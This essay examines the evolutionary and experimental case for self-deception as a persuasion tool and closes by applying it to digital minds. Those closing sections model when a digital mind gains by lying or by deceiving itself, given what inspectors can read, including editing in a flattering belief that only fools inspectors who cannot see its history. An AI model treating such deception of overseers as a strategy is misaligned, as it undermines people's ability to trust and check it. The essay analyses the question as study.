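In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) paid people to write persuasively about a stranger. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes the set-up. The team asked 306 online participants to watch short videos of a man called Mark, stopping at any break if they wished, and then write about him. The team offered some participants a bonus for making Mark seem likable, offered others a bonus for making him seem unlikable, and asked the rest to report what they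 thought. Some participants saw Mark return a wallet first and punch a friend later, and others saw the videos in the opposite order.

In one study, participants paid to praise a man called Mark stopped watching videos of him sooner when the flattering ones came first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found the essays they wrote about him more convincing. These results cover every step of Trivers's argument. But someone who has seen only Mark's good side also has better material for a flattering essay, so it is hard to tell how much of the persuasion came from sincerity.

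*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017) tested whether people become more overconfident when they expect to persuade others. In Munich, 288 people took a short intelligence test in groups of four. The experimenters told half of them that they could later earn 15 euros by convincing an interviewer that they had scored in the top two of their group. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, with money at stake for accuracy. The people expecting interviews put the chance at 62.0% on average, and the others at 57.8%. The true average was 50%, so the prospect of persuading someone accounted for about a third of the first group's overconfidence.

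To see whether confidence helps, the experimenters gave each participant a hint about their result that was right three times in four, so luck made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. In the interviews, each contestant could say only one sentence, stating the chance that they were in the top two. Those who had received favourable hints were rated about 5.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who had received unfavourable ones. Higher confidence improved ratings even among contestants who stated the same number, so interviewers seem to have responded to how they said it.

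Schwardmann and van der Weele's estimates imply that one extra point of private confidence raised a contestant's rating by about 0.32 points. The prospect of an interview raised confidence by 4.2 points, which would raise ratings by only about 1.3 points. Self-deception on this scale would give a net advantage only if its harms were very small, although a small advantage can matter a great deal over many rounds of selection.

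A second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap in confidence, 60.8% against 54.4%. People who had inflated their beliefs in advance did no better in the interviews than people who learned of the interviews only after stating their beliefs. The comparison was weak, because the second group was almost as confident as the first by the end of the interviews. Still, the two experiments give no direct support to the claim that self-made overconfidence leads to success.

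Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, looked for that link in a preregistered study with 600 online participants and then 100 students in a laboratory. Everyone took a general-knowledge test. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well before estimating their score, while the other half estimated first. Online, those who wrote first gave estimates that were 0.65 of a question higher on average, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

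The detailed results support the theory less than the headline result does. Online, both groups underestimated their scores, but the persuaders were off by only 0.6 questions, compared with 1.4 for the estimators, who were trying to be accurate. The wish to persuade therefore made people's estimates of their scores more accurate, although both groups overrated how they ranked against others, and the persuaders did so more. Some participants could also choose ten questions and see whether they had answered them correctly. Online, the persuaders chose a nearly representative set, while the estimators chose questions they were more likely to have got wrong, presumably because they were unsure about those. The laboratory results fit the theory better. There the persuaders chose easy questions and overestimated their scores by 1.3, while the estimators underestimated theirs by 1.6.

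As for persuasion, Soldà and colleagues estimated that each extra question a participant believed they had got right raised the reviewers' guesses by about 0.6 of a question. The effect was clear in the laboratory and in the combined data, but not online. The estimate also assumes that doing the persuasion task first affected the essays only by raising confidence. If participants also wrote better essays because they were fresh, the estimate would be too high.

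Debating tournaments allow a test outside the laboratory because the organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. After fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters rated factual claims that helped their side as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also rated their side's chance of winning the debates in other rooms 5.9 points higher than their opponents did. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Donations to charities connected with the topic did not differ reliably between the two sides before the debate.

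The average effect was only about 21% of the average in comparable laboratory studies, but neither an hour of hearing the other side's arguments nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed it. More experienced debaters shifted less on factual claims but just as much in their confidence that their side would win. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side received higher scores.

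There is less evidence from ordinary life. Scientific American reports that von Hippel and colleagues followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better performance or mental health, which counts against the view that people overrate themselves mainly to stay cheerful or motivated. But the study is correlational, and popularity at school may not lead to reproductive success.

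### Adaptation or by-product?

People might also convince themselves by accident. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) compares Trivers's theory with that of Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that human reasoning was shaped by the need to find arguments that persuade other people. Someone who spends an hour collecting arguments for one side will find that side more plausible. Their change of mind is then a by-product and needn't benefit them.

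The debaters fit this account fairly well. Their judges know that sides are assigned at random, so a debater who privately disagrees with the assigned side has no lie to conceal. Debaters' views shifted toward their own side anyway, partly because they had thought of more arguments for it and failed to correct for that. A defender of Trivers could say that the habit evolved where sincerity mattered and now operates whether or not it matters. That may be true, but it makes the debates poor evidence for the theory.

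The Munich experiment is harder to explain as a by-product, because contestants became more confident before they had argued for anything. They might have started rehearsing, since they didn't yet know they would be allowed only one sentence. But the shift was larger among people who thought confidence helps in interviews, as Trivers would predict, though the statistical support for this was weak.

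The forecast depends on which account is right. If self-deception persists because it persuades, selection will maintain it for as long as persuasion is an advantage. If it is a side effect of one-sided preparation, a mind that learned to correct for that one-sidedness could argue just as well and keep accurate beliefs. Selection would then tend to remove the error wherever it was a disadvantage.

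### Poor lie detectors and good inspectors

Trivers's argument depends on an audience that can tell liars from sincere believers, but Schwardmann and van der Weele note that people in laboratory studies do this only somewhat better than chance. Suppose an audience judges equal numbers of liars and sincere speakers and gets 54% right. It then condemns liars only 8 percentage points more often than sincere speakers. With the earlier gain and penalty, sincerity is worth 0.08 × 25 = 2, which is less than the loss of 3 from self-deception, so lying is the better strategy.

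Laboratory studies may understate how well people detect lies elsewhere. Spouses have years of practice with one face, and recruiters have training. The penalty for being caught also matters as much as the detection rate. If the penalty were 40 instead of 15, for example because exposure meant expulsion from a small band of foragers, the same gap of 8 points would be worth 4 and self-deception would be advantageous. And if self-deception is already common, we should expect poor detection, since the best deceivers would no longer be lying. This reconciles the theory with the laboratory results but also makes the theory harder to test.

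Schwardmann and van der Weele gave some interviewers a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. These interviewers' ratings seemed to follow contestants' real performance rather than their confidence. But only seven of the 48 contestants they met had received a misleading hint, which is too few to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

Audiences can also ignore the speaker and check the claim. A client who phones ten previous customers will discover that a contractor finishes 80% of its jobs on time, whatever the contractor believes. Suppose such checks expose a fraction k of all false claims, sincere or not, and that the remaining claims face the original chances of detection, 40% for a liar and 10% for a self-deceiver. A self-deceiver gets caught with probability k + (1 − k) × 0.1. With a gain of 10, a penalty of 15 and a loss of 3 from self-deception, it does worse than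 an honest mind once k exceeds 0.2, although at that threshold it still does better than a liar.

Lenience towards honest mistakes raises that threshold a lot. If the penalty for sincere believers is 5 instead of 15, self-deception beats honesty until checks expose about 41% of false claims. People have good reasons to forgive sincere errors, but doing so rewards minds that avoid finding out whether their claims are true. The clients who charge 100 for every late job, whatever the contractor believed, don't create this incentive.

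Trivers's mechanism should work best for claims that matter to an audience and are hard to check, such as claims about loyalty, future effort or hidden talent. It should work badly for claims that are easy to check, such as claims about steel. Even when a claim is hard to check at first, a mind that deals with the same partners for long enough builds up a record they can judge it by. Mercier, whom Scientific American interviewed about the experiments, believes overconfidence may backfire in the long run.

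### Who pays for the delusion

The evolutionary psychologist Robert Kurzban complains that the theory gives too little attention to the costs of false belief. In a review of Trivers's book *The Folly of Fools*, Kurzban (2012) finds it odd that a case for the advantages of self-deception contains so many disasters. He thinks a better design would keep the best estimate of the truth and adjust motivation instead. Steven Pinker makes the same objection, which bears on whether acting well requires true beliefs.

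One of the disasters is the crash of Air Florida Flight 90 in 1982. The co-pilot, who was flying the plane, said several times during take-off that the instruments looked wrong. The pilot spoke once, to explain the readings away. Trivers thinks casual overconfidence had served the pilot well on many ordinary days. Kurzban replies that this may have been optimism rather than self-deception. Trivers himself holds that self-deception exists to fool other people, and it is hard to see whom the pilot was trying to fool about ice on the wings.

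NASA is a better example, because it did have an audience. Trivers draws on the physicist Richard Feynman's analysis of the 1986 Challenger explosion. During the race to the moon, NASA had all the support it needed and no reason to mislead anyone. Afterwards it had a large bureaucracy to fund, and had to persuade Congress that a reusable shuttle would be cheap. According to Feynman, the managers who made this case stopped wanting to hear what the engineers knew about safety. Trivers concedes that people study disasters only in retrospect and that such cases aren't yet scientific evidence.

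A delusion can spread within a group even when it harms the group. In a firm of ten minds, for example, each self-deceiver might win 2 for itself, perhaps through promotions, while its bad decisions cost every member 0.5, including itself. The self-deceiver gains 1.5 overall, its nine colleagues lose 4.5 between them, and the firm is 3 worse off. Self-deceivers therefore do better than others in the firm and become more common. Competition between firms pushes the other way, since firms full of self-deceivers lose to accurate ones. The result depends on whether firms fail faster than self-deceivers spread inside them, and on whether self-deceivers can move to another firm before their own fails.

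### Beliefs worn for show

A false belief causes these harms only when it affects something that matters to its holder, and many beliefs don't. In *Enhancing Our Truth Orientation* (2009), Hanson compares beliefs to clothes. In harsh weather people dress to stay warm and dry, and in mild weather they dress to show off their figure, creativity or allegiances. Similarly, people mainly want accurate beliefs when a lot depends on them. When a belief has few direct consequences for its holder, it mainly serves to project an image.

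This is the limiting case of the inequality. If the loss from acting on a false belief is 0.1 instead of 3, self-deception beats lying as soon as others catch liars 0.4 percentage points more often than sincere believers, which even a very poor lie detector might achieve. A citizen's vote will almost certainly change nothing, so she can hold whatever view of trade policy her friends admire and lose almost nothing if it is wrong.

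The penalty also changes, because her friends would punish her for faking her view of trade rather than for being wrong about it. Better evidence about trade would therefore do little to correct her, and she might lose friends if she took it seriously. Displaying beliefs doesn't always work against accuracy. A community of forecasters may admire whoever has the best record, but most groups don't track how often their members are right.

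Hanson's comparison also complicates his forecast that poverty will make minds clear-headed. Even for a mind close to subsistence, false beliefs may do little harm on any subject outside its own line of work. If clients or allies prefer to deal with minds that hold such a belief, selection would reward it. A contractor would then benefit from sincerely believing that its founder was the wisest mind that ever lived.

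## Whether acting well requires believing truly

Trivers's theory of self-deception applies only when there are others to deceive. Some theorists make the bolder claim that a false belief can help a mind even when it has no one to deceive, by leading it to act better than a true belief would. If they are right, selection could spread false beliefs among digital minds that never have to persuade anyone. The usual objection is that a true belief and a good decision rule would produce the same action without the error.

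### Snakes and sticks

An animal that jumps away from a stick wastes a little energy, but one that treads on a snake may die. If it can't reliably tell the two apart, it should jump even when the evidence of a snake is weak, and accept many false alarms. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, use this reasoning to explain a wide range of human biases. Their error management theory predicts that where one kind of mistake has regularly done more harm than the other, selection will have favoured a bias towards the less harmful one.

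Suppose one in ten such objects is a snake, a needless jump costs 1 and treading on a snake costs 50. The animal does best if it jumps whenever

P(evidence | snake) / P(evidence | stick) > (0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 50) = 0.18

The animal should therefore jump even when what it sees is five times as likely to come from a stick as from a snake. If the harm from a bite were only 5, the threshold would rise to 1.8, and the animal should wait for evidence that favours a snake. The theory therefore predicts caution or boldness depending on the stakes. It predicts optimism when failure does little harm and success brings a large benefit.

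Haselton and Nettle would say that an animal that jumps believes it has seen a snake, because they define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) object that this confuses acting as if something were true with believing it. With the figures above, jumping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a snake exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. An animal that puts the chance at 3% and jumps has made no mistake about the world, even if the object turns out to be a stick.

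If a miss is z times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to act when the probability exceeds 1/(1 + z). That threshold is 50% when the two are equally bad, 25% when a miss is three times as bad, and 1% when it is 99 times as bad. McKay and Efferson give the example of George Clooney in a bar. Suppose he needs only a 1% chance of success to approach a woman, and knows that 2% of women are interested. He will approach every woman he meets and seem deluded because he fails 98% of the time, even though his beliefs are accurate.

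False beliefs are hard to detect from behaviour when accurate beliefs would lead to the same actions. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment in which people predicted hits and misses in a computer game about foraging. The sequence was as random as coin tosses, but people bet on streaks. Both kinds of error had equal consequences, so unequal stakes can't explain the bets. However, every way of guessing does equally well in a random sequence, so even people who knew it was random had no reason to guess differently. To show that a belief is biased, an experiment has to give people who hold it a reason to act differently from people with the accurate belief.

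Hearing provides a better candidate, because listeners judge a sound that is growing louder to be closer than an equally distant sound that is fading. Haselton and Nettle suggest that this gives people time to prepare for what is coming. McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and get ready early. That seems to be the better design, but listeners appear to misjudge the distance itself. Either something prevented selection from producing the better design, or the misjudgement has some other cause.

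### A contest over a prize

Suppose two creatures want the same prize, which is worth 10. If only one claims it, that creature gets it for nothing. If both claim it, they fight, which costs each of them 6, and the winner takes the prize. One creature wins only 30% of its fights against this rival, but the rival contests the prize only half the time. The weaker creature's average payoff from claiming is

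0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 10 − 6) = 5 − 1.5 = 3.5

Claiming is worth 3.5 to the weaker agent and refraining is worth 0, so it should claim. But suppose it follows a simple rule and claims only when it thinks it is the stronger. If it knows the truth, it will refrain and get 0. Under this rule, it will claim only if it overrates itself.

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, built an evolutionary model around this rule. Their creatures vary in strength, and each misjudges its rival's strength. In the simplest version, the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount ε. Each creature also adds a bias k to its estimate of its own strength, where k is positive for an overconfident creature and zero for an accurate one. A creature claims the prize if it thinks it is stronger than its rival, and the types that gain more become more common.

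The outcome depends on the ratio of the prize, r, to the cost of a fight, c. When r/c is greater than 3/2, the only stable population is one where everyone is overconfident by exactly ε. When r/c is between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident creatures is stable, and so is a population of accurate ones if the errors of perception are small enough. Below 1/3, underconfidence prevails, sometimes as part of a mixture. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, overconfidence prevails once r/c exceeds about 0.7, and accuracy is stable only at a single value of r/c. In the contest above, r/c is 10/6, or about 1.67, so overconfidence prevails in both versions.

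In the model, a creature so overconfident that it claims every prize does worse than a moderately overconfident one, because it also fights rivals who are obviously stronger. The best amount of bias increases with the size of the errors creatures make in judging each other's strength. If they could judge it perfectly, the weaker one would always give way and there would be no fights. Creatures can't see each other's confidence, so the advantage of overconfidence doesn't come from frightening rivals off.

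Overconfidence does not make the population better off either. Suppose strengths follow a bell curve, ε equals one standard deviation of the difference in strength between rivals, and the prize and cost are still 10 and 6. By Johnson and Fowler's equations, creatures in an accurate population earn an average of 3.1 per contest. A single overconfident newcomer earns 3.9, so its kind spreads. Once everyone is overconfident, they fight so often that the average falls to 2.1. A creature that then went back to being accurate would earn only 1.4.

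### Moving the bias into the decision rule

The overconfident creature needs its false belief only because it follows a bad rule. A creature that weighed the payoffs could correctly believe that it would lose 70% of its fights against this rival, and still claim because it had worked out that claiming was worth 3.5 on average. With these numbers, it should claim even if it were certain to lose every fight, because the rival stays away so often.

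The same is true of the threshold in Johnson and Fowler's model. Suppose a creature in an overconfident population sees a rival who looks slightly stronger, by less than ε. It may have overestimated the rival, in which case it is really the stronger, and the rival will contest the prize half the time. Or it may have underestimated the rival, in which case it will meet a fight and lose. If the two are equally likely, it gets the prize unopposed a quarter of the time, wins a fight a quarter of the time and loses a fight half the time. The average payoff from claiming is

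r/4 + (r − c)/4 − c/2 = r/2 − 3c/4

The expected payoff from claiming is positive exactly when r/c exceeds 3/2, which is also the point at which overconfidence takes over. The overconfident creature claims in just the cases where an accurate creature that weighed payoffs would. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that their creatures act as if they were calculating expected payoffs, and they regard overconfidence as a shortcut to the same behaviour.

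Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, generalises the objection. A venture can be a good bet even if it succeeds only 35% of the time. A mind that acts only when it thinks its chances are above 50% would have to be deluded into believing they are, say, 70% to take that bet, whereas a mind that acts whenever its chances are above 30% could take it with a true belief. Pinker sees no reason why selection should favour the first design, since selection can act only on behaviour.

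He also sees a reason to prefer the second. Someone who always dresses too warmly could make their thermometer read five degrees high, or change their rule about when to put on a sweater. Both would fix the clothing problem, but the adjusted thermometer will read 35°F on a night when it is really 30°F, and they will leave their potted plants outside to freeze. A false belief is likely to cause trouble whenever more than one decision depends on it.

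The creature in the contest has this problem too. Against an equally strong rival that never backs down, it loses an average of 3 by claiming, but it still claims because it thinks it is stronger. A creature that weighed payoffs would stop claiming once it learned that the rival contests the prize more than about 77% of the time. The overconfident contractors are in the same position as the owner of the potted plants, because they set their prices using the same belief that persuades their clients.

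Pinker accepts Trivers's theory when there is someone else to deceive, and objects only to explanations in which a mind deceives itself to motivate itself. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, are less categorical. They distinguish biases in what an animal believes from biases in the outcomes it achieves, and accept that a biased belief can be part of the best available design. They think evolutionary accounts of overconfidence neglect this distinction and may need to explain how the mechanisms that control behaviour came to be constrained.

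### When the better rule is out of reach

Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, propose several such constraints. Animals can seldom accurately track how often each kind of mistake happens and how much harm it does. Even with that information, the calculation would be demanding and error-prone. A biased belief may take fewer resources and give an answer faster. It may also be easier to evolve, because it can use machinery the animal already has.

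How much the effort of calculating matters depends on how often the overconfident shortcut goes wrong. Suppose weighing up a contest lowers a creature's payoff by 1, while an overconfident creature claims the resource without weighing anything. In ordinary contests either creature would claim the resource, so the overconfident one does better by 1. When the rival never backs down, the calculating creature holds back and loses only the 1 from calculating, while the overconfident creature loses 3. The shortcut therefore does better on average if fewer than a third of contests are against rivals who never back down.

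However, a creature can save mental effort without holding a false belief. A reflex could make it claim this sort of prize without forming any opinion of its strength. Pinker points out that if a mind uses a piece of information for only one decision, it can do without the belief altogether. So the effort of thinking explains why a mind might use a crude rule, but not why it would base that rule on a mistaken opinion of itself.

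Johnson and colleagues' point about evolvability helps explain that. If an animal already claims whatever it thinks it can win, a slight rise in its self-confidence will improve its behaviour immediately. Learning to weigh payoffs might take several changes, and an animal with only some of them might do worse than one with none. Natural selection can't take a lineage through a period of doing worse to reach something better, but engineers can keep a half-finished design going until it works. This constraint should therefore limit digital minds less than animals if somebody deliberately designs or edits them, and more if they change only by copying and small random variations.

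McKay and Efferson point out that constraints are hard to reconcile with another popular idea in evolutionary psychology, that the mind consists of many specialised modules. If the modules work independently, selection should be able to perfect each one without harming the others. They suggest that the machinery for accurate belief might take too many resources to run in most or all domains. For a digital mind, that would depend on the price of computing.

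### Searching for a false belief that helps

In the contest, the false belief helps only by changing a decision, so a better decision rule could replace it. A belief that affected its holder in some other way would be harder to replace. McKay and Dennett rejected, for various reasons, every candidate for an adaptive false belief except positive illusions.

| Candidate | Example | McKay and Dennett's assessment |
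|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns | A patient takes his own reflection for a stranger who follows him around | The machinery that forms beliefs is damaged |
| Unavoidable mistakes | Someone believes a skilled liar | The liar benefits, and the believer does not |
| Caution | A pedestrian looks both ways on an empty road | The pedestrian believes only that a car might be coming, which is true |
| Fear of gods who punish | A believer doesn't cheat when nobody is watching | The evidence is mixed, and cautious behaviour might do the same job |
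| Self-deception that fools others | Trivers's theory | They knew of no direct evidence for it in 2009 |
| Placebos | A patient recovers after taking a sugar pill | A by-product of a body that saves its strength until help seems near |
| Positive illusions | A patient is too hopeful about an illness | The belief itself seems to do the patient good |

Experiments published since then have given Trivers's theory mixed support. The case for positive illusions rests partly on data collected in the late 1980s from gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year before the study began. Two-thirds of the men had died by the end of the study. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than the others, even after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and self-rated health.

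The proposed explanation is that hope calms the body's stress response, which does damage when prolonged. If so, the benefit doesn't depend on anything the patient decides to do, and Pinker's adjustment to the decision rule wouldn't replace it. But the men weren't assigned their beliefs at random. Some may have accepted death because they could tell they were getting worse in ways the researchers didn't measure. Even if the hope did help, a designer able to edit a mind could turn down its stress response and leave its beliefs alone.

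Confidence could also help by increasing effort. Suppose a mind tries harder the more it expects to succeed, and its chance of success is 0.2 + 0.5b, where b is the chance it believes it has. The only accurate belief is then 40%. A mind that believes its chance is 80% will be wrong, but it will succeed 60% of the time. McKay and Dennett suggest that people may sometimes have to believe they will win gold to win silver. Pinker would reply that the mind could instead be made more willing to work at any given chance of success. If its chance were 0.4 + 0.5b, the accurate belief would be 80%, and it would succeed more often than the overconfident mind without being wrong. This reply depends on separating effort from expectation, which may be difficult in a brain and in some digital minds.

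Several scholars replied to McKay and Dennett's argument in the journal that published it. The philosopher Owen Flanagan thought that many so-called positive illusions were hopes or attitudes rather than beliefs. A runner who says "I can win this" may be urging herself on rather than making a forecast. The psychologist Carol Dweck doubted that people had evolved to have such illusions, since the illusions often do harm and aren't universal. She thought it more likely that people evolved a readiness to learn whatever beliefs suit their circumstances. David Sloan Wilson and Steven Jay Lynn argued almost the reverse of McKay and Dennett's conclusion, that useful false beliefs are common but positive illusions are a weak example of them.

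McKay and Dennett use Dweck's research to show that a belief can be useful whether or not it is true. Students who learn that intelligence can grow with effort work harder and get better grades, and they would do so even if intelligence were fixed. Similarly, a parent who thinks their child is exceptional may take better care of the child, whether or not the child is exceptional. In such cases, selection favours holding the belief regardless of the evidence, so it is a matter of luck whether the belief is true.

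A useful illusion also has to survive the mind's learning. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes fast overnight, without its owner's knowledge, to give the owner extra time. It works until the owner finds out and starts subtracting ten minutes. Brains make similar corrections automatically. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down or sideways make serious mistakes at first, but within days they move about almost normally. A mind that checked its forecasts against its results would discount its overconfidence in the same way. An illusion is most likely to last where results are scarce, or where something keeps the mind from comparing them with its expectations.

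### Seeing for one purpose and for many

Some theorists think the problem extends beyond opinions about oneself to perception. Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues argued in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) that selection favours senses that show an animal what is good for it, even if they show nothing about the world itself. They compared two ways of perceiving. One estimates the most probable state of the world and uses the payoff of that state. The other registers only the average payoff that each sensation has signalled.

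Suppose two animals each have to choose between two patches of food by smell. A sweet smell means ripe fruit worth 10 in 40% of cases and something worthless in the other 60%. A faint smell means roots worth 6 in 40% of cases and various other foods worth 5 in the rest. The first animal believes that the sweet patch holds fruit and the faint one holds roots, so it chooses the sweet smell because 10 is more than 6, and gets an average of 4. The second animal has no idea what is in either patch, but it chooses the faint smell and gets an average of 5.4.

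Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues compared two strategies for choosing between options. The first estimates the most likely state of the world and acts on the payoff in that state, while the second acts on the expected payoff across all possible states. They proved that if an animal has n different sensations, and the payoffs and the probabilities of world states are picked at random from all the possibilities, the second strategy strictly beats the first with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This minimum is 78% for ten sensations and 98% for a hundred.

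The mathematics is sound, but the strategy that represents truth in the theorem is a poor one because it makes a single best guess and discards the other possibilities. An animal that remembered that a sweet smell means fruit only 40% of the time would work out the average payoffs, choose the faint smell and do as well as its rival. The theorem shows that best guesses are a bad basis for action, but not that any strategy outperforms one that uses accurate probabilities. Choosing payoffs at random also removes the regularities that make knowledge of the world useful, such as the fact that a slightly larger fruit usually has slightly more to eat.

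Marlene Berke and colleagues replied in 2022 with simulations of evolution in which animals had more than one goal. Someone may want a stick as kindling one day and as a weapon the next. A sense that showed only how well the stick would burn would be useless in a fight. Animals could have a separate sense for each purpose, but perception is mostly automatic and doesn't change with every new goal. Berke and colleagues found that, under those conditions, selection favoured senses that showed the world much more accurately. A person who can see that a stick is long, heavy and dry can work out what it is good for, including purposes that no ancestor ever had.

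Digital minds might be able to rebuild their perception for each new task, which would weaken this argument. But a mind would need to know something about the world to work out which features the new task required, so it would have to keep an accurate picture somewhere.

### What a capable agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an artificial agent cannot learn to pursue a wide range of goals just by picking up good habits, without learning how its surroundings work.

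Richens and colleagues consider an agent in a world with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals have up to n steps, such as repairing a machine by carrying out a series of operations in order, or else fetching an engineer. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who could watch this agent's choices could work out the probabilities that govern its world.

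The method resembles finding out what a gambler thinks of a coin. Offer the gambler a choice between betting that the coin will land heads at most 20 times in 100 and betting that it will land heads more often than that. Then raise the number to 21, 22 and so on. A good gambler will switch bets at about the point where the number matches the coin's true chance of heads. In the same way, the agent's choices between pairs of incompatible goals reveal how likely each action is to have each result. If the true probability is P, the error in the recovered figure is at most

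√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the probability P is 0.3 and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible chance of success. If it can handle goals of 101 steps, its choices must determine P to within about 7 percentage points. If it can handle 10,001 steps, they must determine P to within about 0.7 points. An agent that achieved only a tenth of the best possible chance would still need to be accurate to about 2 points with 10,001 steps. Long plans require accurate knowledge because success depends on so many steps.

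The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its world, but a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of it. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a small simulated world with 20 states and five possible actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the world's probabilities with a small average error. That error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

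This weakens the argument for useful illusions suggested by the poisonous berries example, in which a dislike of the taste made up for a false belief. Someone else gives the agents in the theorem one goal and then another, and a dislike that happened to correct a mistake for the first goal wouldn't help with the second. A mind that has to take whatever work it can get is in much the same position.

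Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can perform perfectly without learning anything about the probabilities in its world. A digital mind that did a single routine task could be such an agent. If a future economy consists mostly of narrow specialists, we can infer little from the theorem about what they will believe.

Even a general agent can be wrong about rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the 101-step agent in the example could be wrong about its probability by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the probability itself. It could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard. The theorem also doesn't cover beliefs that have no bearing on any of the agent's goals, such as what happened before its world began or how wise its founder was. Hanson expects people to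 hold such beliefs for show.

A mind's knowledge of itself is a harder case. If the overconfident contractors had to plan long projects in which each stage depended on finishing the one before, their own on-time rate would be one of the probabilities they needed to get right. A contractor that planned as if it would meet 95% of its deadlines would expect to finish ten stages without a delay about 60% of the time, but at its true rate of 80% it would do so only about 11% of the time. A competent planner would have to allow for that difference somehow.

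But the theorem applies only to what an agent does. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent plans with the model that can be recovered from its behaviour, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A contractor's schedules could therefore leave room for one late job in five while the part of it that talks to clients sincerely believes that 95% of jobs finish on time. Pinker would call this genuine self-deception, because one part of the mind has the accurate figure and controls what information the other part receives.

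## Whether minds that can be read, edited and copied would still deceive themselves

A contractor whose planners know its real record while its salespeople sincerely quote a better one is organized to persuade an audience. Human audiences judge sincerity by watching faces and listening for hesitation. A digital mind has no face, but someone might be able to inspect its beliefs directly. Whether such a mind would still deceive itself depends mostly on who can inspect it and how far back in its history they can see.

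### What changes when a mind is software

Trivers's argument for self-deception holds only if audiences catch liars more often than sincere believers, and the difference is large enough to outweigh the harm of acting on a false belief. If nobody can read a digital mind, that condition fails. The mind sends only the words it chooses, and it can redraft them first. Keeping track of both the truth and the lie takes only a little computing power. Milder punishment for honest mistakes doesn't help self-deceivers either, because clients can't tell which mistakes were honest. A liar with an accurate belief then does better than a self-deceiver, since it makes fewer bad decisions.

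A mind is readable if others can inspect its beliefs or intentions directly or infer them reliably. If inspectors could read what a contractor believes about its record but not how it came to believe it, they would catch most liars but miss most self-deceivers. If they could also see which files the contractor opened and when it stopped looking, they could tell a biased search from an innocent mistake. The table uses the same made-up stakes as before (a gain of 10, a penalty of 15 and a loss of 3 from acting on the false belief) and assumes that inspectors catch either 10% or 90% of offenders.

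| What inspectors can read | Liars caught | Self-deceivers caught | Liar's average | Self-deceiver's average | Honest mind's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Present beliefs | 90% | 10% | −12.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Beliefs and how they arose | 90% | 90% | −12.5 | −15.5 | 0 |

Self-deception is the best strategy only when inspectors can read beliefs but not their history. So greater transparency doesn't always reduce false belief. A society that began inspecting beliefs might replace its liars with sincere believers in the same falsehoods. Even fairly unreliable inspection of histories would prevent this, because with these stakes honesty becomes the best strategy once inspectors catch more than 28% of self-deceivers.

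Easy editing makes a false belief less harmful to the mind that holds it. The pump seller who talks herself into trusting her pumps still trusts them after the sale. A digital contractor could install a flattering belief before a sales meeting and restore the accurate one before setting its schedule. If that removed nine tenths of the harm, the loss would fall from 3 to 0.3, and self-deception would work better than lying once inspectors caught liars 1.2 percentage points more often than believers. But the edit is part of the mind's history, so the contractor would fool only inspectors who can't read that far back.

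Easy copying mostly helps the audience. A client could question a copy of the contractor a hundred times, resetting it after each interview so it couldn't remember its earlier answers. If a liar slips up in 1% of interviews, and the slips are independent, a hundred interviews have a 63% chance of catching it. Contractors might refuse to hand over copies, for fear that clients would put them to work. But they can't so easily stop clients from comparing results, and all the copies share one track record. In 100 jobs, the overconfident contractors will finish about 80 on time. A contractor that was punctual 95% of the time would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing that badly. Minds with many copies should therefore find it hard to sustain false claims about their past performance. But there is no such record against which to check claims about what a newly modified mind will be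 able to do.

### A belief that makes rivals back down

In all these cases, the false belief helps by making a claim credible. A belief that others can see may also work as a commitment, because it fixes in advance what its holder will do.

If two equally strong rivals fight over a prize worth 10, each wins half the time and suffers damage worth 6, so fighting yields 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 on average. Two accurate minds would rather toss a coin for the prize, which yields each an average of 5. But if one becomes convinced that it wins 90% of fights, it values a fight at 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3 and will fight if it has to. A rival that can see this expects −1 from fighting and 0 from giving way, so it gives way, and the deluded mind takes the whole prize without having to test its belief.

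A belief that the rival can't see deters nobody and leads its holder into fights that yield −1. If both rivals hold the belief, neither backs down, and each loses 1 after expecting to gain 3. Selection would therefore make the visible delusion more common until five in six minds had it. Believers and accurate minds would then do equally well, averaging 0.83, compared with 5 in a population of accurate minds. In Johnson and Fowler's model, by contrast, rivals couldn't see each other's confidence.

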